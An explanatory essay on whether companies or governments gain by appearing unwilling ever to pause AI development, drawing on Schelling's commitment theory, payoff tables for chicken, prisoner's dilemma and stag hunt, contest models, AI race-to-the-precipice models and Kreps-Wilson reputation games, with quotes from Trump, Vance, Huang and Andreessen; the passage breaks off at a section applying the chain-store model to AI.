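# The Strategic Value of Appearing Unstoppable in AI Competition

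## What it means to appear unstoppable, and why an actor might want to

An actor, meaning a company or government, has a reputation for never pausing if its rivals believe it will keep developing artificial intelligence (AI) whatever they do and whatever risks appear. A pause is a deliberate halt or delay in developing more capable AI, and slowing is a lower rate of progress without a halt. A reputation for never pausing could benefit the actor if its rivals stopped competing because they no longer hoped to win. But it might instead lead them to spend more, stay away from negotiations or use force. Economists and nuclear strategists have studied similar problems since the 1950s, and most of the evidence comes from their work because competition over AI is still recent.

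Companies and states both take part in that competition. The leading laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Elon Musk's xAI competes with them, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Nvidia designs the chips on which most of these firms train their models, so it tends to earn more the faster they go. Behind the companies stand the United States and China. The American government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and the Chinese government keeps tight control over how its own companies use AI. The two sides are far from equal. Chinese companies own about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an estimate that Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, cites to argue that China is not close to catching up. (Hyams, a former chief executive of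 the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards.)

### Four messages

Public talk about racing mixes four claims: "we will not pause", "we cannot pause because others will not", "nobody can stop this technology" and "we will win anyway". A rival would have reason to treat each differently.

A speaker who says "We will not pause" is stating their own intention. When the White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable" (*White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan*, 2025). This was not literally a promise not to pause, since a country with a lead could pause for a month and still win. President Donald Trump came closer to such a promise on 14 September 2026, in a phone call that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put on loudspeaker at a conference in Los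 Angeles. Trump said that AI called for great care but that this was no reason to halt the industry, and Huang agreed, according to a Korean report by 황 (2026), *젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화⋯"AI 늦추는 전략은 잘못"*.

"We cannot pause because others will not" attributes the speaker's choice to rivals. Trump argues similarly in the epigraph to the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), which calls American technological dominance a national security imperative as "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies". Taken at face value, this reason for racing would disappear if the competitors stopped, so a rival could fairly offer to stop together. Trump's wording leaves less room for such an offer because the stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, which few rivals would accept. Hyams also disputes the premise and expects Chinese companies to slow down if American ones do.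 Much Chinese progress relies on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it dangerous to talk of slowing only if rivals slow, because a company has a duty to be safe whatever its peers do. Altman was speaking in San Francisco in September 2026.

The claim that nobody can stop this technology implies that nobody, including the person making the claim, can decide whether it goes ahead. The idea was prominent in effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. Its best-known proponent, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos and presented the growth of intelligence as a consequence of thermodynamics. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought a similar outlook to a much wider public in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist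 Manifesto", which portrays markets and innovation as a machine that spirals upward without end. Yet Andreessen also wrote, in a passage that Hyams quotes, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", which implies that deceleration is possible. Vice President JD Vance expressed the same worry at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Much accelerationist writing warns about regulators, and it is hard to believe both that they are about to stop a technology and that nothing can.

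"We will win anyway" is a claim about ability. Rubio and the two White House advisers who signed the introduction to the Action Plan wrote that the AI race "is America's to win", although they also called the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". Vance told the Paris audience that the United States led in AI and that the administration "plans to keep it that way". An actor can be this confident and still be willing to pause, because a developer with a long lead can stop for a while and stay ahead. If a developer insists that it cannot pause even for a week, it is admitting that its lead is small.

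### Whom the speakers address

Rivals are seldom the obvious audience for claims of being unstoppable. Andreessen's manifesto ends by inviting readers to join in, with the words "The water is warm", as Jones (2023) noted in *Fortune*. His investment firm, a16z, made the invitation explicit in its notes to the podcast episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, where it hoped listeners would "join us in this Techno-Optimist movement". Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) re-released the episode on 1 January 2026. A venture capital firm depends on attracting founders and investors, so the manifesto works at least partly as recruitment.

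Vance was speaking largely to European governments. The Washington Times (2025) highlighted his line that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but his sharpest words were about reports that foreign governments might tighten the rules on American technology companies: "America cannot and will not accept that". Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, identified the European Union, the big technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party as the speech's three audiences. In the passage that best fits the last of these, recorded in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, and promised to "block such efforts full stop". This threat was against theft and misuse, and would leave a rival free to race with its own models.

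The Action Plan is a weaker candidate than it first appears. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described its focus as American supremacy in the race with China, but most of the text consists of instructions to federal offices, and its introduction promises policies that the administration "can deliver for the American people". The plan also reached a business audience. In one of the reactions held by The American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, praised the plan's "mission to win the AI race" and its removal of roadblocks.

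Huang's best-known contribution came on 15 September 2026 at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, where he said "We don’t need any new laws" and later advised, "run as fast as you can". The host claimed an audience of 10,000 in the room and 10 million online, according to *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026). Many of them were presumably customers. *AI progress and responsibility* (Albertson, 2026) said Salesforce meant the appearance to amplify its product launches, one of which was a model built on Nvidia technology. Investors were listening as well. Nvidia's shares had fallen 3.4 per cent the day before, amid fears that a slowdown would cut spending on AI, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. But Huang also advised that an AI company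 that feels "out of control" should halt or slow down, according to *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026).

Hyams reads the whole genre more suspiciously, arguing that accelerationists found "delay is murder" was losing them the American public and turned to the threat from China as a better argument against regulation. Hyams writes as a campaigner, and motives are hard to prove. But one of the supporting facts is persuasive: the administration that warned of losing to China also reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, which is odd if it wanted to hold back a competitor it feared.

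None of these speakers says they aim to deter rivals from developing AI, but some may, and rivals can read speeches meant for other people. Foreign rivals may even find a vow made to voters or shareholders more credible than a direct threat, because the speaker will face consequences at home for breaking it. But rivals can also easily explain the vow by what the speaker wants from the home audience. The chipmaker wants to sell chips, and the politician wants data centres built. A Chinese official or a competing laboratory would therefore learn rather little from such talk about what the speaker would do if pausing looked prudent.

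### Schelling's two drivers

The main theoretical reason to want a reputation for being unstoppable comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a bargainer can become stronger by giving up options. In the usual illustration, two drivers head towards each other down the middle of a narrow road. Each wants the other to swerve, because swerving alone is humiliating, but if neither swerves, both die. As long as both can steer, each can hope the other will swerve first, so both keep going.

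Now suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other. The first driver can no longer swerve, so the other swerves to avoid dying. The first driver gets a better result by having fewer choices. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who popularised the detail of the wheel in *On Escalation* (1965), added that the trick fails if the other driver isn't looking or if both drivers try it.

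Schelling's point holds only if the actor has really lost the option to swerve, the rival learns of this in time to react, and the rival would rather swerve than collide. The last condition is the doubtful one for AI. A collision here would be a disaster that harms both sides after both have cut corners on safety. A rival that considers such a disaster unlikely, or defeat just as bad, has no reason to swerve.

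Being unable to stop has another drawback, which the story of the two drivers tends to hide. A driver without a steering wheel can't avoid a pedestrian either. An AI developer that had truly made itself unable to pause could not pause for its rival, as it intended, but it also could not pause if it found that its own next model was dangerous. Unlike the drivers' contest, which ends in seconds, AI development goes on for years, and the developer will learn a good deal along the way that it would like to be able to act on.

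### Resolve, commitment and irrationality

Kahn's driver had other tricks, such as getting into the car visibly drunk. A drunk driver and a driver with no steering wheel both go straight on, for different reasons. A sober driver with a working wheel might do the same if they would really rather die than lose face. All three look the same to an onlooker until somebody tries to change the driver's course.

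The sober driver has resolve, which means caring enough about the outcome to accept great losses or risks for it. A large enough danger or a good enough offer will still move a resolved actor. Commitment is a step an actor takes to remove or penalise its own option to change course, so that others can rely on what it will do. A committed actor may care very little about winning and still be unable to turn back. Irrationality here means failing to weigh consequences at all, so neither threats nor offers work on an irrational actor.

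The accelerationist statements mostly express resolve. Andreessen's claim about lost lives is an argument from consequences, so evidence that racing would cost more lives than it saved ought to reverse his conclusion. Huang's allowance for companies that feel out of control has the same form. Rubio's "non-negotiable" sounds like a commitment, but nothing in the Action Plan prevents the government from changing its mind. The Action Plan even notes that Trump rescinded the previous president's AI order on taking office, and the next president could do the same to the plan. It also calls for evaluations of advanced models and monitoring of "emerging and unforeseen risks", which would make little sense if the government were determined to carry on whatever the monitors found. A company has an additional difficulty, since its own government can order it to stop, but it can make stopping expensive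 for itself, for instance through spending and contracts.

Trump's remark to Huang about the dangers of AI, "The whole thing is a hoax", fits none of the three neatly. A leader who thinks a risk is imaginary will ignore warnings about it while reasoning normally from that belief. Observers abroad may mistake this for irrationality. A serious accident could reveal the difference, because it can change what a person believes.

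### How a rival might react

A rival that takes the reputation seriously has four broad options: give way, match the effort, refuse to negotiate, or attack.

The strategy is meant to make rivals give way, which means they stop competing for the most capable systems and settle for something else, such as cheaper products or access to the leader's models on the leader's terms. A rival will give way only if it finds second place tolerable. Its belief that the actor can win probably matters as much as its belief that the actor will refuse to stop.

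A rival that finds second place intolerable is likely to match the effort. It may have been holding back a little, hoping the other side would do the same, and a reputation for being unstoppable ends that hope. Huang already reasons this way, citing Chinese competition as a reason for America not to slow down, as 황 reported. Officials in Beijing can reason the same way about Washington.

Refusing to negotiate follows almost directly from the definition. An agreement to pause is worth signing only if the other party might keep it, and an actor known for never pausing cannot credibly promise to do so. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that Altman called for a compact between Washington and Beijing in September 2026. Chinese negotiators who believed that the United States would never stop would have little reason to offer anything in return for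 its signature. The reputation would then hurt the United States too if it later wanted a pause.

The rival's remaining option is to attack the project by sabotaging its computers or bombing its data centres. Force is expensive and invites retaliation, so a rival would normally try almost anything else first. An attack becomes more tempting when the rival believes both that the actor will win and that it will never pause, because the rival then sees no chance of catching up or reaching a deal.

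## When a rival gives way and when it speeds up

If a rival is certain that an actor will never pause, the rival only has to decide whether to race or pause in response. Its choice depends on how much it minds losing and how much it fears an accident.

### Three payoff tables

Game theorists write such choices as tables of payoffs. In the tables below, each side either pauses or races. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the actor's payoff first and the rival's second.

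Chicken is the game Schelling's two drivers play. Each side would most like to race while the other pauses, but both do worst if they both race.

| Chicken | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Actor pauses | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Actor races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

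| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Actor pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Actor races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In an AI race with this structure, both sides prefer a joint pause to any other outcome, and each side's worst outcome is pausing alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival pauses | Rival races |
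|---|---|---|
| Actor pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Actor races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival believes the actor's vow to race, only the bottom row of each table is left, and the rival picks the action that gives it the higher payoff in that row. In chicken, the rival gets 2 by pausing and 1 by racing, so it pauses and the actor gets 4. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the rival gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it races and the actor gets 2. If both had paused, the actor would have gotten 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 4 in the stag hunt.

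How much an actor loses by making the vow depends on whether the joint pause was within reach. Two sides that play a prisoner's dilemma only once will both race anyway, so the actor loses nothing by vowing to race. If they play it repeatedly, each may hold back because it expects that if it cheats, the other will race from then on. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American think tank RAND, worked out when such a bargain can last. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance.) The bargain is easier to keep when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. But it always depends on each side holding back in return for the other doing so, and an actor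 that will race regardless cannot take part.

A player free to choose what it commits to does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both sides move at once. An equilibrium is a pair of moves that neither side would want to change alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites this result from von Stengel and Zamir (2010), who allow the player to commit to a random mixture of moves. An actor that vows to race in a stag hunt commits to the wrong move. If it committed to pausing instead, the rival would pause too, and both would get 4.

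### When effort provokes effort

Developers also choose how hard to race. In a 1985 study of competing firms, Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced terms for how rivals respond to each other in such choices. Efforts are strategic substitutes if more effort by one side makes the other do less, and strategic complements if it makes the other do more. The rival's response depends on the return on its next unit of effort. An actor's spending can leave a rival much worse off overall and still raise the return on the rival's next billion dollars, in which case the rival speeds up.

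In 1984, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analyzed how much an established firm should invest to make itself a tougher competitor before a newcomer responds. If the newcomer will stay in the market regardless, a firm facing strategic substitutes should be a "top dog" and invest heavily, because the newcomer will shrink. A firm facing strategic complements should be a "puppy dog" and stay small and inoffensive to avoid provoking a fight. But if the firm can keep the newcomer out altogether, it should invest heavily in both cases. A vow never to pause might therefore be worthwhile if it drove a rival out of frontier AI completely, even where a vow that failed to do so would only make the rival work harder.

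### How badly the rival wants to win

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, applied similar reasoning to competitions in which each side spends effort to win a prize. He found that when the two sides are unequal, a favourite that can commit in advance puts in more effort than it otherwise would, and an underdog that can do so puts in less.

A simple version of the contest shows why. Each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort, so if the leader spends *x* and the rival *y*, the rival wins with probability *y*/(*x* + *y*). Both lose what they spend, whoever wins. A rival that values winning at *V* then does best to spend √(*Vx*) − *x*, or nothing if that figure is negative.

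Suppose winning is worth 150 to the leader and 50 to the rival. If they choose at the same time, the leader spends 28.1 and the rival 9.4. The leader wins three times in four and nets 84.4 on average, while the rival nets 3.1. If the leader instead commits to spending 50 before the rival chooses, the rival's best response is to spend √(50 × 50) − 50, which is zero, because any spending would cost it more than the resulting chance of winning is worth. The leader then wins for certain and nets 100.

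The result changes if the rival also values winning at 150. When both sides choose at the same time, each spends 37.5 and nets 37.5. If the leader commits to 50 as before, the rival still spends 36.6, and the leader nets 36.6, slightly less than without the commitment. The rival's net also falls, to 26.8, but it stays in the race. Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proved that in a broad family of contests between two equal sides, committing to a particular effort never raises a player's payoff.

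The next table keeps the leader's prize at 150 and gives the leader's best possible commitment as the rival's stake grows.

| Value of winning to the rival | Leader's net if both choose at once | Leader's best commitment | Rival's effort in reply | Leader's net with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.4 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 75 | 66.7 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 100 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 18.8 | 56.3 |
| 150 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

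To drive the rival out, the leader has to spend as much as the rival thinks winning is worth. If that is more than half of what winning is worth to the leader, the leader does better to let the rival compete. If winning is worth the same to both, the leader gains nothing by committing.

In AI, rhetoric that makes defeat look fatal raises the rival's stake and can destroy the deterrence it was meant to produce. A Chinese government that expected only to lose some export markets might sit near the top of the table. If it took the White House's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance literally, it would sit much lower. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see this danger in American arguments for a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all mental tasks. They point to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,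 who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and conclude that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. An actor that wanted its vow to deter would do better to pair it with assurance, a believable promise that a rival who complies will not be harmed afterwards.

The same arithmetic suggests that talking tough is a poor strategy for a laggard. When its opponent raises its effort, the side that is ahead does best to raise its own (efforts are complements), while the side that is behind does best to cut back (efforts are substitutes). With stakes of 150 and 50, a rival that raised its effort from 9.4 to 12.5 would push the leader from 28.1 up to 30.8. If the rival instead publicly limited itself to 4.2, the leader would ease off to 20.8 and both would gain. The rival would net 4.2 rather than 3.1, and the leader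 would net 104.2, more than the 100 it gets by scaring the rival away. Even a strong favourite may therefore do better to wait for a weaker rival to announce modest plans than to announce ambitious plans of its own.

Possajennikov proved that with three or more competitors, commitment raises a player's payoff even among equals. If three identical companies each value winning at 150 and choose their spending at the same time, each spends 33.3 and nets 16.7. A company that commits first to 56.3 nets 18.8, because the other two cut back to 28.1 each. Total spending still rises, from 100 to 112.5. A model with three or more competitors fits the rivalry among American laboratories better than the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

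*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) offers some experimental support. Favourites who could move first committed more effort than they would have in simultaneous play. Underdogs often chose the best response, though not always, and the two sides together wasted a significantly larger part of the prize. The value of the commitment depends on the underdog calculating correctly, so relying on it is risky when the stakes are high.

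The contest model assumes that a loser gets nothing for its spending, which makes deterrence look easier than it would be in AI. A company that comes second in AI still has a model to sell, and a country still has data centres and trained engineers. Such a rival loses less by staying in the race than the formula implies, so the leader would have to commit more to push it out.

### What happens when racing is dangerous

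The contest also leaves out accidents, which are central to an early model of AI development in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

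When two teams know each other's capabilities, the weaker one can overtake only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the capability gap between them. If the leader's safety is *s* and the gap is Δ, overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The weaker team therefore has no reason to try once the leader's safety is down to Δ/*e*. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.3, the leader can deter its rival while remaining completely safe. If enmity rises to 1, so that the other team's success seems as bad as a disaster, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3 to deter its rival, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Enmity plays the same role here as the rival's stake did in the contest.

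Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities tends to increase the danger. In one case they modelled, two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities that may lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. Teams that discover they are closely matched take risks that uninformed teams would not. However, full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. An actor that advertises its strength to look unstoppable may still reveal that the race is close, and the model implies that this would make both sides less careful.

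No team in that model can make a vow, because all the teams choose at once. Later models come closer because they consider how to respond to a rival that always races. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. Among the simple patterns they compare, the only stable one at low risk is for both firms to race. At intermediate risk, it is also stable for both to keep pace with safety research, and at high risk that is the only stable pattern.

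At intermediate risk, a firm will race if it believes its rival will never slow. In one example, a firm with a small lead considers slowing until its rival catches up. Against a rival that always races, slowing earns the firm 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, while racing at once earns 0.3448, so it races. The difference is tiny, but both firms lose more than that by racing, because both would have preferred to pace together. At high risk, the leading firm gains by slowing briefly before it resumes racing, even against a rival that always races.

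In this model, the leading firm is the one that slows down. Only the most advanced system creates danger, so a trailing firm that stops while the leader continues gives up profit without making anyone safer. The leader can't frighten a trailing firm into pausing, because that firm may be terrified of an accident and still have no reason to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company. When firms can hide their newest systems until release, each is tempted to build up a lead in secret, which makes pacing harder to sustain. In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they model stopping as irreversible and find that if firms have too little trust that a rival would ever stop, they race until disaster in every equilibrium.

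States behave similarly in the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to maximise safety. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, and none if it paused. Suppose that the winner takes everything, the countries are equally capable, and there is little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the model's scale). The formulas then imply that each country will join a mutual pause if a catastrophe would be more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. To pause while the other races, it would need to think the catastrophe at least 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures the countries are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If one country then convinced the other that it would race, a possible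 joint pause would become a race.

In a case where one country has a clear lead, it would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader will pause against a racing laggard once catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, but the laggard will pause against a racing leader only once it is 16.4 times as bad. Racing rather than pausing quadruples the laggard's chance of winning, from 3 to 12 per cent, while the leader's rises only from 62 to 88. Roussel and colleagues call the resulting situation "subversion", in which a responsible frontrunner pauses while a desperate laggard keeps racing.

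In the contest with stakes of 150 and 50, however, the underdog dropped out. The two models differ because effort costs money in the contest, whereas the only drawback of racing in Roussel's model is danger. Which model is more realistic probably depends on the rival. A company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars may give up if investors conclude that it cannot win. A government that thinks its survival is at stake will worry much less about the cost.

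### The dispute over which game it is

Many defenders of racing treat AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dismissed hopes for a safety treaty as "fanciful". The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes that passage and disputes it. Much of the disagreement is over the risk of an accident and the value of second place.

Abraham and colleagues put both into one formula. Developing AGI first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates at the expense of safety, both lose *c*. A careful country has a chance *x*, less than one half, of beating one that accelerates. The gain from accelerating while the other side is careful is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. For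 example, first place might be worth 100, the shared loss might be 15 and the careful country's chance might be one in four. If second place is worth 20, the gain is 20 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If second place is worth 60, the gain falls to 10 and a joint slowdown becomes stable, although the accident risk is unchanged. Another RAND study, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), likewise found that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

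Chicken cannot occur in the model of Abraham and colleagues. A country always accelerates if it expects its rival to, because the shared danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They list this among the assumptions that future work might change. A believed vow to race would make the rival give way, as in chicken, only if the second racer added more danger than the first. That might be the case if each reckless project were a separate chance to lose control of a system. But if the danger from each project were large enough, both countries would want to pause whatever the other did, and the country that made the vow would be better off breaking it.

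The 2026 forum post places the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt at the risk of doom where racing alone is no better than a joint pause. Racing alone leads to either winning or doom, while in a joint pause nothing happens. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone stops being attractive at a 10 per cent chance of doom. If doom is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. In this comparison, the boundary does not depend on how bad losing is.

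That seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who find that the value of second place can decide the matter. But the two sources mean different things by holding back. In the forum post, if both sides pause, nobody builds the technology and nobody loses. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI however careful both are, so a careful country can still be beaten. Fear of coming second is therefore a reason to break a slowdown but a much weaker reason to break a complete halt. The fear returns if either side suspects that the other's halt is temporary.

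Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it. States that put survival first should prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. (Two of the payoffs in their table appear to be swapped, since the table makes restraint the better choice even against a rival that races.) They also explain how a sensible state could still race. For example, the United States might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers a Chinese system as disastrous as losing control of its own, it will build. A government that believed its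 rival's vow never to pause would put the second figure close to 100 per cent.

The gloomiest view is that both sides will race even if they know the technology is unsafe. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this condition the "suicide region". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models it formally. In the model, the first country to deploy AGI gets nearly the whole prize if the system behaves as intended, and causes a global catastrophe if it does not. Because the catastrophe would harm both countries equally whoever launched, only the prize affects a country's choice between launching first and waiting for an equally unsafe rival to launch. This reasoning is persuasive if the rival is bound to go ahead, but a government that could rely on the other side to wait would have to count the catastrophe as a consequence of its own decision.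 When a country vows never to pause and a frightened rival fully believes it, the rival can no longer rely on that country to wait, and is pushed towards a launch that both should fear.

It is uncertain how bad second place would be. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. He says a first strike that disarmed a well-prepared opponent would be too complex to rely on and impossible to test, and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. If Fearon is right, China could lose the race and remain secure, so it would have less at stake and be easier to persuade to hold back. But Karl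 Mueller, in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Chinese leaders who hear American officials promise dominance have some reason to doubt that they would be secure if they lost.

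## How a small chance of real fanaticism can deter

Most rivals will suspect that an actor who claims it will never pause is bluffing, since a company or government that finds its next model dangerous has good reason to stop. But economists showed in the early 1980s that this kind of bluff can work even on people who suspect it. They modeled two types of actor: a committed type, who follows one fixed course whatever the consequences, and a strategic type, who weighs harms and benefits. If rivals see even a small chance that they face a committed type, a strategic type can gain by acting like one.

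### The chain-store paradox

The research grew out of a puzzle in *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) about a company with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local challenger decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain can either start a price war that hurts both or share the market. Sharing is cheaper in any single town, but it seems sensible to fight the early challengers so that later ones stay away.

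In the last town, the chain has no later challenger to deter, so it will give way, and the challenger, knowing this, will open a shop. In the second-last town, the only point of a price war would be to deter the last challenger, who is coming anyway, so the chain gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every challenger opens a shop and the chain never fights. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the odd implication that even if the chain has fought every challenger so far, the next one should still expect it to give way. Selten (1974) called the gap between this logic and plausible behaviour "disturbing" and thought that only a theory of limited rationality could explain it.

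A vow never to pause can lose its credibility in the same way. If everyone knows which generation of models will be the last that matters, a strategic actor that finds that generation too risky will pause, because it no longer gains anything from a reputation for never pausing. Rivals who foresee this will not believe the vow in the generation before, or in the one before that.

### Adding a small doubt

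Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept Selten's game but made the challengers slightly unsure about the chain, which they call the incumbent. A strategic incumbent has the payoffs below, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1.

| What happens | Challenger gets | Strategic incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | *a* |
| Challenger enters, incumbent gives way | *b* | 0 |
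| Challenger enters, incumbent fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

A committed incumbent enjoys fighting and always fights. At the start, challengers think there is a small probability, called the prior, that the incumbent is committed. A challenger that enters gains *b* if the incumbent doesn't fight and loses 1 − *b* if it does, so the challenger enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below *b*.

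The solution again works backwards from the last round, where a strategic incumbent gives way and only a committed one fights. The last challenger therefore stays out if it thinks the probability that the incumbent is committed, *p*, is above *b*.

With two rounds left, a strategic incumbent has a reason to fight, because it loses 1 by fighting but gains *a*, which is greater than 1, by scaring off the last challenger. If *p* is already above *b*, it always fights. If *p* is below *b*, it cannot always fight, because a fight would then not change the last challenger's estimate, and that challenger would come anyway. It also cannot always give way, because a single fight would then convince everyone that it was committed, which would make fighting worthwhile. So it fights just often enough that a challenger who sees a fight raises its estimate to exactly *b*.

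Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, gives a revised estimate (the posterior) after a fight of *p* divided by the total chance of a fight. For the posterior to equal *b*, the total chance of a fight must be *p*/*b*. The second-last challenger stays out if that chance is more than *b*, which means *p* is more than *b*². Each extra round multiplies the threshold by *b*, so with *n* challenges left, a challenger stays out whenever *p* is greater than *b*ⁿ.

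Suppose there are 100 challengers, *b* is 0.5 and the prior is 1 per cent. With seven rounds left, 0.5 to the power of seven is about 0.8 per cent, just below the prior. With six left, the figure is about 1.6 per cent, just above it. The first 94 challengers therefore stay out. The next one enters, because the total chance of a fight has dropped to 32 per cent. If the incumbent fights, the estimate that it is committed rises to 3.1 per cent. Each later fight doubles the estimate, until it reaches 50 per cent before the last round. If the incumbent gives way once, the estimate falls to zero and all the remaining challengers enter. With *a* equal to 2, a strategic incumbent earns 188 on average, compared with nothing in Selten's version.

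The 94 challengers who stay out put the chance that the incumbent is a fanatic at only 1 per cent. Their estimate never changes, because nobody challenges the incumbent and so nobody learns anything about it. They stay out because they expect even a calculating incumbent to fight in order to keep looking like a possible fanatic. Kreps and Wilson conclude that, for deterrence, appearing willing to fight may matter more than being willing.

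Lowering the chance that the incumbent is a committed type changes little in a long game. Even if that chance is one in a thousand, challengers stay out while ten or more rounds remain. Milgrom and Roberts calculate that when staying out is worth at least three quarters as much as entering unopposed, at most 4 challengers would ever take on an incumbent that always fights if the chance is about one in a thousand, 9 if it is one in a million and 14 if it is one in a billion.

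Milgrom and Roberts also explain why challengers might have such doubts. The incumbent could have bound itself to fight, or it could be an organisation of many people whose combined decisions do not serve any single goal. An AI company whose investors, staff and chief executive want different things fits the second description. Challengers may stay out even if they know the incumbent is strategic. In one of Milgrom and Roberts's examples, both challengers know this, but the incumbent is not sure that the second one does. It would therefore fight the first to avoid revealing to the second that it is strategic, so the first stays out.

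### How well AI fits the model

In AI, the incumbent would be a leading company or country, and a rival would challenge it by deciding to pay for another generation of frontier models. The leader would fight by continuing development even when pausing or making a deal would be better for it in the short run. A worrying test result might create that situation.

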